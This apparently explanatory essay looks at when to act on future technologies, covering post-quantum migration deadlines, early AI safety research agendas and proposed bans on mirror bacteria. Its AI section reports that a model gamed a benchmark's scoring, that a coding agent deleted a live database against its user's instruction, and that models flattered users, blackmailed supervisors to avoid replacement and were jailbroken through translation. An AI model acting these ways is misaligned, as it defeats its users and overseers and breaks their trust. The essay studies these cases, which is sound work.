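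The deferral criterion would have allowed this early start because physicists were already trying to build quantum computers. But someone who took a working prototype as the sign that an effort was serious would still be waiting. Żarski and colleagues say that present machines have hundreds to a few thousand physical qubits, far too few to threaten RSA-2048.

### How far away the machine is

Estimates of how many physical qubits a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048 have fallen steeply. Physical qubits make frequent errors, so most of them would be used for error correction.

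| Date of estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumption about the hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Each qubit connects only to its neighbours on a flat chip |
| May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Early 2026 | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Each qubit connects to ten others |
| October 2026 | About 23,000 | 3.14 days | A special "cat" qubit never makes one of the two main kinds of error |

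The last estimate is from Pappalardo (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes another proposal that would use as few as 10,000 atoms. The lower figures require fewer qubits, but those qubits are harder to build, so only the first two rows are a fair comparison. Between those rows, the estimate still fell twentyfold in six years because the attack improved, with no improvement in the assumed hardware.

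An observer who counted only the qubits in existing machines would have missed half of the progress, because the resources needed to factor RSA-2048 were also falling. They may keep falling. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to redesign the calculation. Toffolis are among its most demanding operations, and the 2019 design needed 2.7 billion of them.

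Researchers may also keep some of their progress secret. In March 2026, a Google team estimated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that fewer than half a million qubits could break a common elliptic-curve cipher in minutes. The team withheld its design for the attack but published a mathematical proof that it had one. By June, other researchers had published a design that needed similar resources.

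However, the conventional estimate may understate the requirement. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculates it using measured error rates. The median is 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the 90% range spans a factor of about forty. Anyone who sets a deadline from the conventional estimate is therefore using an optimistic figure. A defender may be right to do so, provided nobody mistakes that figure for the most likely outcome.

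### The deadlines in force

In May 2022 the United States set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible from federal systems by 2035. Executive Order 14412, which the Federal Register (2026) published in June 2026, set an earlier date for the most important systems. NIST's final guidance followed on 27 October.

| Who | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare | Full migration by 2029 |
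| US agencies, most important systems | Keys by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| US agencies, remaining systems | 2035 |
| US national security systems | New commercial purchases must support the new ciphers from 2027; systems that can't run them go by 2030 |
| European Union members | Start by the end of 2026, high-risk uses by the end of 2030, as much as feasible by 2035 |
| Australia | 2030 |

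*NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (Coker, 2026) gives the companies' target, and GSMA's *Post Quantum Government Initiatives by Country and Region* gives Australia's. Canada has milestones in 2031 and 2035. NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods in its own standards after 2030 and forbid them after 2035.

By Mosca's inequality, an agency that replaces its key exchange at the end of 2030 and has secrets that must last ten years is safe only if nobody has a capable quantum computer before the end of 2040. Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and other companies that one could appear within five years. If one appeared at the end of 2031, its owner could read every ten-year secret recorded under the old ciphers in the previous decade. In FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans*, Ann Dunkin, a former chief information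 officer at the US Department of Energy, called the 2031 deadline "way too late."

Agencies may also miss the deadlines. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that none of the 24 agencies it reviewed had fully completed all three steps it checked: listing their vulnerable systems, working out the funding they needed and testing the new ciphers. The digital-rights group EFF expects some devices will not be ready in time, and recalls that shops' payment terminals were among the last to change when SHA-1, an older security method, was retired.

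### When nobody knows the attack

Defenders in this case have an unusual amount of information. They know from Shor's algorithm which ciphers will fail, and researchers can use it to estimate the size of the machine. They can test a proposed replacement by trying to break it, and earlier migrations show how long the work takes. Even so, "quantum-resistant" means only that nobody has found a good attack.

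For molecular manufacturing or advanced AI, *y* is as uncertain as *z*. If nobody knows what protection would consist of, preparation could take five years or fifty. It is then easy to claim that preparation time *may* exceed warning time, so following the rule would mean preparing for almost anything. It makes more sense to start with a cheap study of what preparation would involve and how long it would take, which would at least replace one of the guesses with an estimate.

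Cryptographers have also faced attacks of this less definite kind. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's process until 2022, when two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke it without a quantum computer. Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?* says this took 62 minutes. Users would have had no warning. The best preparation for such a surprise is to build systems in which engineers can quickly swap one cipher for another.

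### What waiting is worth

The breaking of SIKE is also the best argument for waiting. A hospital that had installed it in 2021 would have paid for two migrations, and its records would have been less safe in between. Researchers have broken another candidate, Rainbow, using ordinary computers. A third, HAWK, had survived two rounds of evaluation before its designers withdrew it in July 2026 after a new attack.

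Later work can be easier as well as better informed. Many organisations can now get some of the new methods through an ordinary update, because Java, Apple's operating systems and other widely used software include them. Żarski and colleagues conclude that people can easily replace key exchange now, while signatures are still difficult. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda had been drafting an article that recommended replacing key exchange first and allowing more time to adapt internet protocols to the new signatures, which are much larger. He abandoned it because he came to think the work had to be finished by 2029 rather than 2035.

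Engineers can start early without relying entirely on a new cipher by combining it with an older method, so that an attacker has to break both. OpenSSH, a program that administrators use to control distant computers, now does this by default. NIST regards such combinations as temporary because they add cost and complexity.

If waiting a year to prepare saves *S*, and being caught unprepared costs *L*, waiting is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of being caught unprepared by less than *S* / *L*. For example, if a year's delay saves $5 million and preparation would avert $100 billion of loss, the delay is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by less than 0.005 percentage points, or one in 20,000.

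If migration takes ten years, postponing it by a year leaves people unprotected in the eleventh year as well as the first ten. The added risk is the chance that the machine arrives in that eleventh year. If that chance is 0.5%, the delay would save $5 million and add $500 million to the expected loss.

The answer changes if waiting saves more. An organisation that could save $1 billion by letting old equipment wear out before replacing it would break even at one percentage point. With a 0.5% chance in the eleventh year, it should wait. But the organisation may be counting only its own losses. A hospital that postpones migration keeps the saving, while its patients suffer most of the harm if their records leak. This is one reason for governments to set deadlines instead of leaving each organisation to choose.

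### When the date is a wide range

Nobody knows *z*, so it is best expressed as a spread of probabilities. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one-in-seven chance that a machine able to break RSA-2048 would exist by 2026, and an even chance by 2031. No such machine is publicly known in late 2026, which is consistent with his estimate. A planner who assumed the machine would arrive in 2031 and that migration would take ten years would have started in 2021 and accepted an even chance of finishing too late.

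People can easily make the same mistake with any forecast quoted as a single year, including the AI researchers' forecasts of when machines will outperform people. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 15% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 15 years and 50% within 20 years. Suppose also that preparation takes 10 years and would avert a $100 billion loss.

| Start | Finish | Chance that the technology comes first | Expected loss |
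|---|---|---|---|
| Now | Year 10 | 15% | $15 billion |
| In 5 years | Year 15 | 30% | $30 billion |
| In 10 years | Year 20 | 50% | $50 billion |

Counting back from the median gives the bottom row. Moving from the top row to the middle row adds $15 billion to the expected loss, so waiting the extra five years makes sense only if it saves more than $15 billion. Even people who start immediately have a 15% chance of being late, which is a reason to protect the most valuable things first.

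Now suppose everyone is sure that the technology will arrive between year 18 and year 22. The median is still year 20, but people can wait eight years without adding any risk, because they will still finish by year 18. If the median stays the same and preparation takes less time than the median, more uncertainty about the date is usually a reason to start sooner, because it makes an early arrival more likely, though people often give it as a reason to wait.

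Not every uncertain danger calls for immediate work. If the chance of arrival is 0.001% in each year, a year's delay adds $1 million to the expected loss and saves $5 million, so waiting is better. It remains better each year until the estimated chance rises or the saving shrinks.

People can apply Mosca's inequality to a range of possible dates by first deciding how much risk they will accept. With the probabilities in the table, someone who will accept a 15% chance of failure should set *z* at 10 years, even though the median is 20. If their data must stay secret for six years, they have four years to migrate.

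They can also give each task its own starting date. MeriTalk's *OMB Issues Marching Orders to Agencies for PQC Migration* describes a US schedule that begins with inventories in 2026 and 2027, followed by trials and the most important keys, with signatures left until 2031 and the remaining systems until 2035. An inventory costs little compared with new equipment, doesn't depend on which cipher survives, and has to come before nearly everything else. Postponing it for a year could delay the whole migration by a year, but a low-risk system might be replaced later without delaying anything else.

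## Judging whether useful work can be done this early

Most unbuilt technologies have no equivalent of Shor's algorithm to show what will need protecting. People who would rather wait can therefore accept that the danger is real, and even close, but argue that nobody can protect against a design that doesn't exist. Ng took this view when he said he didn't know how to work productively on evil AI.

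### Turing and the punch cards

Alexander's readers imagined Turing fighting hackers in 1945 with a locked box for punch cards. The box would have made sense for a machine that read its data from cards, but it would not have stopped someone breaking in over a network fifty years later.

The real history gives less support to waiting, because people had already begun to prove results about security that apply to every computer. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can work out, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. In the 1980s Fred Cohen adapted the argument to show that no program can identify every possible computer virus without mistakes. In a classified report finished in September 1945, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a message is perfectly secret if the sender scrambles it with a random key of the same length and never reuses the key.

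These results have lasted because they don't depend on how anyone builds the computer. But they would not have prevented most hacking, which exploits mistakes in particular programs or tricks people into giving away their passwords. Someone working in 1945 could have learned a few general truths about security, but very little about what to do in practice.

### Alexander's answer

Alexander admitted that the comparison with Turing might be right. But he was proposing to study problems that affect broad classes of minds, so that people would understand them by the time engineers had to solve them. He thought his critics were instead imagining that someone wanted to write an artificial conscience in 2015 and install it in an AI in 2075.

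One of his examples was *wireheading*. People with electrodes in certain parts of the brain will press a button thousands of times to stimulate themselves, and lose interest in everything else. A machine that learns by maximising a score might similarly tamper with the score. A machine that multiplies probabilities by payoffs could also fall for Pascal's mugger. He also worried about machines that follow the words of an order but miss its meaning, such as one that brings peace by killing everybody. He said he would be extremely surprised if future AI used neither learning from rewards nor formal decision-making.

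Alexander gave three reasons not to leave such problems to later researchers, who would know much more about the design. First, weaker systems might mislead them, because a machine could behave well only while people were able to stop it. Bostrom calls this the *treacherous turn*. Alexander compared it to heroin. Animals never evolved a defence against the drug because none of them was clever enough to make it. Second, AI might improve too quickly for anyone to study it at the human level. Third, even without such a jump, time might be short. Researchers' median forecast for human-level AI was then 2040, 25 years away. That might not be enough time, since nobody had found a general solution to Pascal's wager in 345 years.

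The last example can also support the opposite conclusion. A problem that has gone unsolved for 345 years may well stay unsolved for another 25, and then the money would do more good elsewhere. The treacherous turn is a better reason to start early, but it also makes early research harder. Researchers in 2015 had only weak systems to learn from, and if those systems are misleading, the researchers would have had to rely on argument.

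### Two agendas from the period

Some people did start early, so we can now examine their work. In December 2014 MIRI published *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a plan by Soares and Fallenstein. They chose problems that they could make progress on immediately, that few other people were studying, that mattered for safety in particular, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI.

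Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory for safe AI like the one Claude Shannon developed for chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Shannon described an ideal program that would search through every possible sequence of moves. No computer could finish that search, but programmers learned from the idea what their shortcuts had to approximate.

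One of their problems was how to design an AI that lets people switch it off. If the AI expects 10 points for finishing its task and none if somebody presses the off button, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If the designers offer 20 points for shutting down, the AI gains by getting somebody to press the button. One proposal, called utility indifference, adjusts the points so that the AI expects exactly 10 either way. The AI then has no reason to interfere with the button, but also no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and Fallenstein considered this only a partial solution.

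Another problem was how an AI could trust a more intelligent successor. An AI that decides by formal proof cannot simply conclude that its successor is reliable because they reason the same way, since Kurt Gödel showed that a sufficiently powerful and consistent proof system cannot prove its own consistency.

Eighteen months later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) looked instead for problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They thought talk of superintelligence led to needless speculation. They illustrated five of these problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot and suggested experiments for each.

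### Which problems turned up later

Both agendas came before the large language models that now dominate AI, so they are a fairer test of foresight than examples chosen in hindsight, such as Sandberg's. The table includes all five problems from the 2016 paper and the off-button problem from 2014.

| Problem | Early example | Later case |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | A robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes | In 2025, when testers at METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program, it found the answer that the scoring software had already calculated and returned that |
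| Side effects | A robot knocks over a vase that is in its way | In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database after its user had told it to change nothing |
| Oversight that people can afford | Nobody has hours to inspect every office the robot cleans | In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that had learned to flatter users, partly from their quick ratings |
| Safe exploration | A robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though they were being tested, not trained |
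| Unfamiliar conditions | A robot uses harsh factory cleaning methods in an office | In 2023 researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating requests into languages such as Zulu |
| Resistance to shutdown | An AI stops people from pressing its off button | In simulations, models tried to blackmail supervisors who planned to replace them |

Some of these matches are loose, especially the fourth, but the record is still good for a short list. The rest of the 2014 agenda has done less well. Four of its six topics concerned how an ideal reasoner should model the world, make decisions, handle uncertainty about mathematics and trust its successors. MIRI researchers made real progress on uncertainty about mathematics in 2016, but developers don't appear to use the result in today's models.

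This is partly because AI took another form. In a 2023 survey of the field for Asterisk magazine, the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote that people had long pictured AI as a machine whose rules somebody writes in code. Developers now train neural networks on enormous amounts of data and struggle to find out what rules the networks have learned. But Soares and Fallenstein were writing about machines smarter than any person, so the fact that current products don't use their ideas doesn't prove those ideas wrong.

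### Which methods survived

The most successful method began as a way to oversee a system using less human time. Amodei and colleagues suggested having people judge a small part of a system's work, training a second program to predict those judgements, and using its predictions to train the system on the rest. One of them, Paul Christiano, had been writing about such ideas since 2015. In 2017 he and others taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing people pairs of short clips of its movements and asking which looked better. This took about 900 comparisons, or less than an hour of a person's time.

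Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). By 2019 his colleagues had applied the method, now called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to language models. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, and most large developers still use some version of it.

The method has a weakness that people noticed early. In the 2017 work, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object sometimes moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Training on people's approval teaches a system to say what they want to hear. Asterisk gives an example from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If the Catholic Church had trained an AI around 1500, it would have marked the AI down for saying that the Earth goes round the Sun.

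*Trip wires*, another suggestion from 2016, are also still in use. Researchers give a system an opportunity to cheat and watch whether it does. Amodei and colleagues warned that a capable system might recognise the trap. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes remarked that it was probably being tested.

Penalties for side effects have fared worse. If designers penalise a robot for every change from the starting state, it will also try to stop people from changing things. Designers could instead compare the results of its actions with what would have happened if it had done nothing, but doing nothing can itself cause a lot of damage if the robot is carrying a heavy box. Developers today mostly restrict what agents can access and make them ask permission instead.

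### What the researchers say now

Christiano still defends his work on human feedback. He always expected the method to have problems with more capable systems, and wanted it in use so that people could study the failures and build something better. But he also thinks that the great majority of effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems much closer to being dangerous, which someone could cite as a reason to wait.

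MIRI has judged its own record much more harshly. It started a separate, more engineering-heavy research effort in 2017, and by the end of 2020 its leaders had concluded that this had "largely failed". In December 2024 MIRI said that alignment research, its own and other people's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It now prioritizes persuading governments to stop the most advanced AI development.

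MIRI's staff don't all agree. One said in 2024 that research was still what the institute did best. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, another gave the personal opinion that the original programme was "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to how people discuss AI agents. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 announcement thought only ten to twenty people had ever tried original approaches, which was too few to show that the problem was hopeless.

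These verdicts are easier to reconcile than they look, because MIRI was asking whether the work would prevent human extinction. Research can fall far short of that and still be worth doing.

### How much the early work changed

It is hard to say what would have happened if nobody had started early. Both agendas mention a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary program had to design a circuit that produced a regular signal, and instead designed a radio that picked up the signal from nearby computers. Engineers had encountered reward hacking twelve years before the first agenda, without worrying about dangerous AI. Amodei and colleagues also acknowledged that other researchers had already studied safe exploration and unfamiliar conditions at length.

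The agendas probably helped people see such incidents as examples of one problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned several of the problems into small computer games. Two standard learning programs learned to earn the visible reward well, but did badly when the designers wanted something else. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) cites both agendas as work it builds on. Citations are good evidence of influence, but they can't show how long researchers would have taken to define the problems on their own.

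The same uncertainty applies to people and institutions. Amodei and Olah went on to help found Anthropic, but they were already talented researchers at Google. Their careers also helped their ideas spread, since people who run AI companies can decide which methods those companies use. *AI in 2025* reports that more than 300 people attended an alignment workshop that December. In May 2026, Singapore hosted its second international meeting on research priorities, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Most of this growth came after ChatGPT, which probably attracted more people than any research agenda did, but the newcomers found experienced researchers to learn from.

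Human feedback is the clearest case for early work having had an effect, because most machine-learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical. Even he believes somebody would have developed it eventually. If so, the early work made it available sooner, perhaps by a few years.

Training with human feedback also made AI more useful, and so more profitable to build. One critic thought ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and attributed most of that effect to human feedback. Christiano replied that other kinds of training would have worked nearly as well, and guessed that his work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Nobody can check either figure. Szilard's search for a chain reaction would also have risked bringing a dangerous technology forward.

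### Three tests for an early project

The record suggests asking three questions about a proposed project. Will its results hold across different designs? Can people check those results now? Will the work keep some value if the technology takes another form?

| Early work | Holds across designs? | Checkable at the time? | Value if the technology changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locking up punch cards | No | Yes | Almost none |
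| Shannon's proof about secret keys | Yes | Yes, by proof | High |
| Describing reward hacking | Yes, for anything trained on a score | Yes, in small experiments | High |
| Learning from human judgements | Yes, if feedback can change the system's behaviour | Yes, in small experiments | Moderate |
| Trusting a successor by formal proof | Only if the AI relies on something like formal proof | The mathematics, but not its relevance | Some mathematics and trained researchers |

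To apply the first test, a researcher can write down three very different ways someone might build the technology and check whether the project would matter for each. The second test needs more care, because a correct proof can still be about the wrong kind of machine. For the third, a funder can ask what would be left if the main assumption failed. Trained people usually remain useful, since they can move to the next problem.

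These tests can also improve the guess that a $2 million study would avert 1% of the damage. That share is the product of three other guesses. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the results still apply when the technology arrives, a 25% chance that nobody would otherwise have found them in time, and a 20% reduction in the damage if both are true. Multiplying these gives 1%, which yields the same expected saving of $10 million.

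If the results depend on one design and have only a 1% chance of still applying, the expected saving falls to $500,000 and the study isn't worth its cost. It breaks even at a 4% chance. A project can therefore be a good investment even if it will very probably prove irrelevant, a risk that Soares and Fallenstein openly accepted. But a funder also has to subtract any harm the project does by helping people build the technology sooner.

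The second test would exclude some work that Alexander thought essential. If dangerous behaviour appears only in systems too powerful to stop, no experiment on a weaker system can settle whether a safeguard will work. A funder who takes this possibility seriously could keep a small part of the budget for theory that nobody can test yet, and set a date for deciding whether to continue. After about three years, MIRI stopped treating its 2017 research effort as its main focus, and most of the projects it had in mind would have been hard to judge much sooner.

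## Restricting a technology before anyone builds it

A ban stops other people's work, some of it valuable, so banning a technology requires a stronger case than studying it does. Before the technology exists, there is very little evidence on which to base that case.

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what people now call the *Collingridge dilemma*. While a technology is new, people can easily change or stop it, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. For example, oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, when few engines depended on it. Some doctors objected at once, but convincing evidence that low doses harm children came decades later, when refineries and engines everywhere relied on lead. The last country to sell leaded petrol for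 cars stopped in 2021. Sandberg adds that the people with a stake in a technology have rarely heard of it when they could influence it most.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily reverse. For most technologies, that means letting the work go ahead in small steps and correcting the mistakes. But the same advice favours a ban on an organism that copies itself, because a government can later lift a ban, whereas nobody could recall a bacterium that had spread around the world.

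### Why biologists fear mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from one form and its DNA entirely from one form. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that somebody might eventually make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) explained that evolution could not have produced such an organism, because evolution works in small steps and making one would require reversing every molecule in a cell at once. So the absence of mirror bacteria from nature is not evidence that they couldn't live there.

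They thought a laboratory might succeed because chemists can make ever larger mirror molecules, mostly in the hope of longer-lasting drugs, and biologists are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone could one day combine the two skills. Work on assembling cells has since advanced. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* describes SpudCell, which researchers at the University of Minnesota assembled from chemicals in 2026. It copied its genome, grew and divided for a few generations, but it is not mirrored and not really alive.

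The danger comes from the same reversal. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, and might respond weakly or not at all to mirrored ones. Most antibiotics, the viruses that kill bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat them would also be weak or ineffective against mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would spread through many ecosystems and cause widespread deadly infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people. The 299-page technical report accompanying their article warned that such organisms could "directly drive vulnerable plant and animal species to extinction" (quoted in McCarty and Moorhouse, *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*).

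Making a bacterium dependent on an artificial nutrient would not solve the problem. The bacterium might evolve to survive without the nutrient, laboratories have accidents, and other people could copy the method and leave out the safeguard.

Some of the 38 authors who warned about mirror bacteria had wanted to make them. The Express Tribune's *'Mirror bacteria' synthesis could pose threat to humanity, experts warn* names Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, as one who had worked towards a mirror cell. Most of the group say they were sceptical of the danger at first. This makes their warning more credible than an outsider's, since they were arguing against their own research. But scientists who looked at the evidence and stayed sceptical would not have signed, so the group's agreement doesn't show what biologists in general think.

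### How long there is to decide

The article said that the capability was "likely at least a decade away" and would take large investments and major technical advances. Two of its authors, writing in Think Global Health, estimated 10 to 30 years. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who also signed, was less sure. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), which gives a range of 10 to 50 years, he says, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

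Two years after the warning, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) still puts mirror life ten to 30 years away. If the original range was right, its lower end should now be about eight years. Dario Amodei argued in January 2026 that sufficiently powerful AI could shorten the wait considerably, though he meant systems more capable than any that existed then.

Under the deferral criterion, nobody would need to act yet. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be trying to create a mirror organism. But the research organisation RAND concluded in 2026 that there are few reliable early warning signs, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. It also concluded that containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, which would leave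 no warning time for anyone who waits for that experiment.

### What the scientists asked for

Adamala and colleagues wanted authorities not to permit research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and funders to say they would not pay for it. They also wanted to stop anyone from making a complete set of mirror genes or mirror proteins, and suggested monitoring purchases of some ingredients. They asked for no new limits on mirror molecules for drugs, or on the many kinds of synthetic-cell research that don't lead directly to a mirror bacterium.

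A narrow ban of this kind can be justified at a much lower chance of disaster than a ban on a whole field. In the invented example of a $100 billion disaster, a restriction that lost $20 billion of useful research and averted 80% of the damage broke even at a 25% chance. Suppose a narrow ban loses only $100 million of useful work, because chemists can make the same drugs in other ways, and averts 40% of the damage, because some people ignore it. It breaks even at a 0.25% chance. The outbreak that Adamala and colleagues describe would do far more than $100 billion of damage, so the break-even chance would be even lower.

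### What other scientists doubt

Much of the case against mirror bacteria is extrapolation. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports an objection based on glycans, the sugar chains that help an immune system tell its own cells from foreign ones. Glycans already vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may cope with unfamiliar forms better than the warning assumes. According to the news site KZ24, British government advisers also said that although a mirrored structure might help a bacterium hide from the immune system, it might hinder some of the ways bacteria infect ordinary cells.

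Researchers can test part of this without making a mirror organism. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run computer simulations that suggest few existing antibiotics would work. Its biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady thinks the next step is to check the claim about immunity, which he says should not be hard for a funded laboratory. If immune systems turned out to recognise mirror molecules well, the case for a ban would be much weaker.

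Confirming whether mirror bacteria would outcompete natural ones in the wild would require making some, which the ban is meant to prevent. Anyone who demands direct evidence of harm before agreeing to a restriction is therefore asking for someone to first make bacteria that could cause that harm.

The larger disagreement is over how much else to restrict. Fady finds people in biosecurity more cautious, while those in medicine and biotechnology worry about losing useful products. More than 20 approved medicines already contain at least one mirror-image amino acid, and etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of them.

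### Where the line runs now

Official bodies have moved quickly for a technology that doesn't exist. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million to a group that wanted to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. In 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks. Participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, in California, signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not support attempts to create mirror life, while Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

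In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers called the risks of mirror organisms "extraordinarily high" and recommended a global forum to work out rules. On 28 July the United States published a stricter policy, announced in NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A footnote in ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) lists creating mirror organisms as work that federal money may not support. Scientists and officials met again in Singapore at the end of September.

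| Work | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Creating a mirror organism | US federal agencies may not fund it; no binding global ban exists |
| Making a complete set of mirror genes or proteins | Adamala and colleagues want governments to prevent it; scientists have not agreed on a line |
| Making a mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins | Disputed |
| Making mirror molecules for drugs and research | Allowed, and nearly everyone wants it to continue |

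The American rule restricts funding rather than the research itself. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, notes that the policy does not ban privately funded work and that stopping all such research would require further legislation.

Gérard Escher of the Geneva foundation GESDA prefers a few clear, narrow red lines to broad frameworks that try to anticipate every danger, according to *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (GESDA, 2026). A narrow line is easier to agree on and restricts less research. But if it forbids only the last step toward a technology, people can legally take every earlier step, until the last one is easy. The Straits Times article, by academics who co-hosted the Singapore meeting, therefore suggests increasing scrutiny as research combines more of the necessary abilities.

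Many of the people Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has consulted still feel it is too early for rules. She asks what signs would show that and who is responsible for watching for them, but nobody seems to have answered her.

### Weather as a weapon

Diplomats have usually tried to restrict a technology only after someone has built it. In January 1946, six countries resolved that the new United Nations should set up a commission on atomic energy. By then the United States had already bombed two cities, and many countries were unwilling to give up the option of building the weapon, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes in its comparison with mirror bacteria. Two treaties, however, came before the weapons they covered were in effective use.

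From 1967 to 1972 the American military seeded clouds over South-East Asia, hoping extra rain would muddy the enemy's supply routes. The results were uncertain. After the programme became public, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Environmental Modification Convention, which opened for signature in 1977. Its members promise not to manipulate the environment as a weapon against each other if the effects would be widespread, long-lasting or severe. They may still do research and change the weather for peaceful purposes.

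No army is known to have broken the rule on any large scale, but the treaty is probably only a small part of the reason. Sandberg calls the technology of the time limited and unreliable, and militarily useful weather control still doesn't exist. A general who wants to flood a road can do it much more reliably by bombing a dam. The convention may have discouraged some governments from funding research, but it has never been tested against a country that had a working weapon and wanted to use it.

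### Lasers that blind

The protocol on blinding lasers is a better test, because the weapons were nearly ready. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering a portable one for sale, and the US Army had developed a rifle-mounted one, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. Governments adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995, and it came into force in July 1998. It bans using lasers designed to blind people permanently, or passing them on to anyone else. It does not cover lasers that dazzle people temporarily, lasers that damage cameras and sensors, or range-finders that blind somebody by accident.

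The Red Cross said the ban on blinding lasers was the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to outlaw a weapon of military interest before its use on the battlefield. Countries have largely supported the protocol, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon. Sandberg notes that armies have developed dazzling lasers and lasers that blind equipment, which may partly get round the protocol.

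He also thinks interest in blinding lasers is low. That is part of the explanation, but armies had paid to develop them, so there was some demand. More probably, the protocol succeeded because it banned a weapon that armies wanted only mildly and left them the lasers they wanted more. Its timing also came about as close as anyone has to escaping Collingridge's dilemma, because negotiators could look at actual devices and say exactly what they were banning, while no army had yet trained its troops to depend on them.

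### When bans hold

Sandberg compares these treaties with many other restrictions, including Canada's ban on margarine, which lasted from 1886 to 1949 largely because the dairy industry wanted it. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority can decide and enforce the rules. They tend to fail when many parties are involved and people have strong reasons to want the technology and can develop it cheaply and out of sight. American controls on exporting encryption in the 1990s failed because anyone could copy the code.

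| Condition | Hostile weather control | Blinding lasers | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work or its use is easy to see | Doubtful: a seeded storm looks like any other | Partly: the devices are small, but doctors could recognise the injuries | Doubtful: the steps are expensive, but they happen in ordinary laboratories |
| Few people want it | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for now |
| One authority controls it | No, but only governments were likely to try | No, but armies are the main customers | No: there are many funders, laboratories and countries |

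Low demand is the only condition that clearly favours all three bans, and it also clearly favours the restrictions on human cloning. Demand for mirror bacteria is low because they offer little that chemistry can't supply, but it could rise. RAND lists people who might still try to make them, including those who reject the warnings, those who think they could control the organism, and those who want a weapon.

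Sandberg found that none of the bans he looked at was watertight. This matters much more for mirror bacteria than for the other two. If one army uses a blinding laser, people suffer, but the protocol can still protect others. One escaped mirror bacterium could do all the damage the ban was supposed to prevent.

A ban that doesn't stop everyone can still help by keeping the number of capable groups small, because each extra group adds to the chance of an attempt. Adamala and colleagues had a similar aim when they asked for rules that would keep everyone several difficult, expensive and slow steps away from making a mirror bacterium.

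Sandberg also found that bans affect research more than finished technologies, which favours early restrictions. Scientists generally work in the open and need grants and the respect of their colleagues, whereas criminals don't. But a funding ban only affects people who need that funder. In 1996 Congress stopped federal agencies from paying for research that destroys human embryos, but private donors and state governments kept the field going. Someone with a rich backer could similarly pursue mirror life in the United States.

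### The harm that early restriction can do

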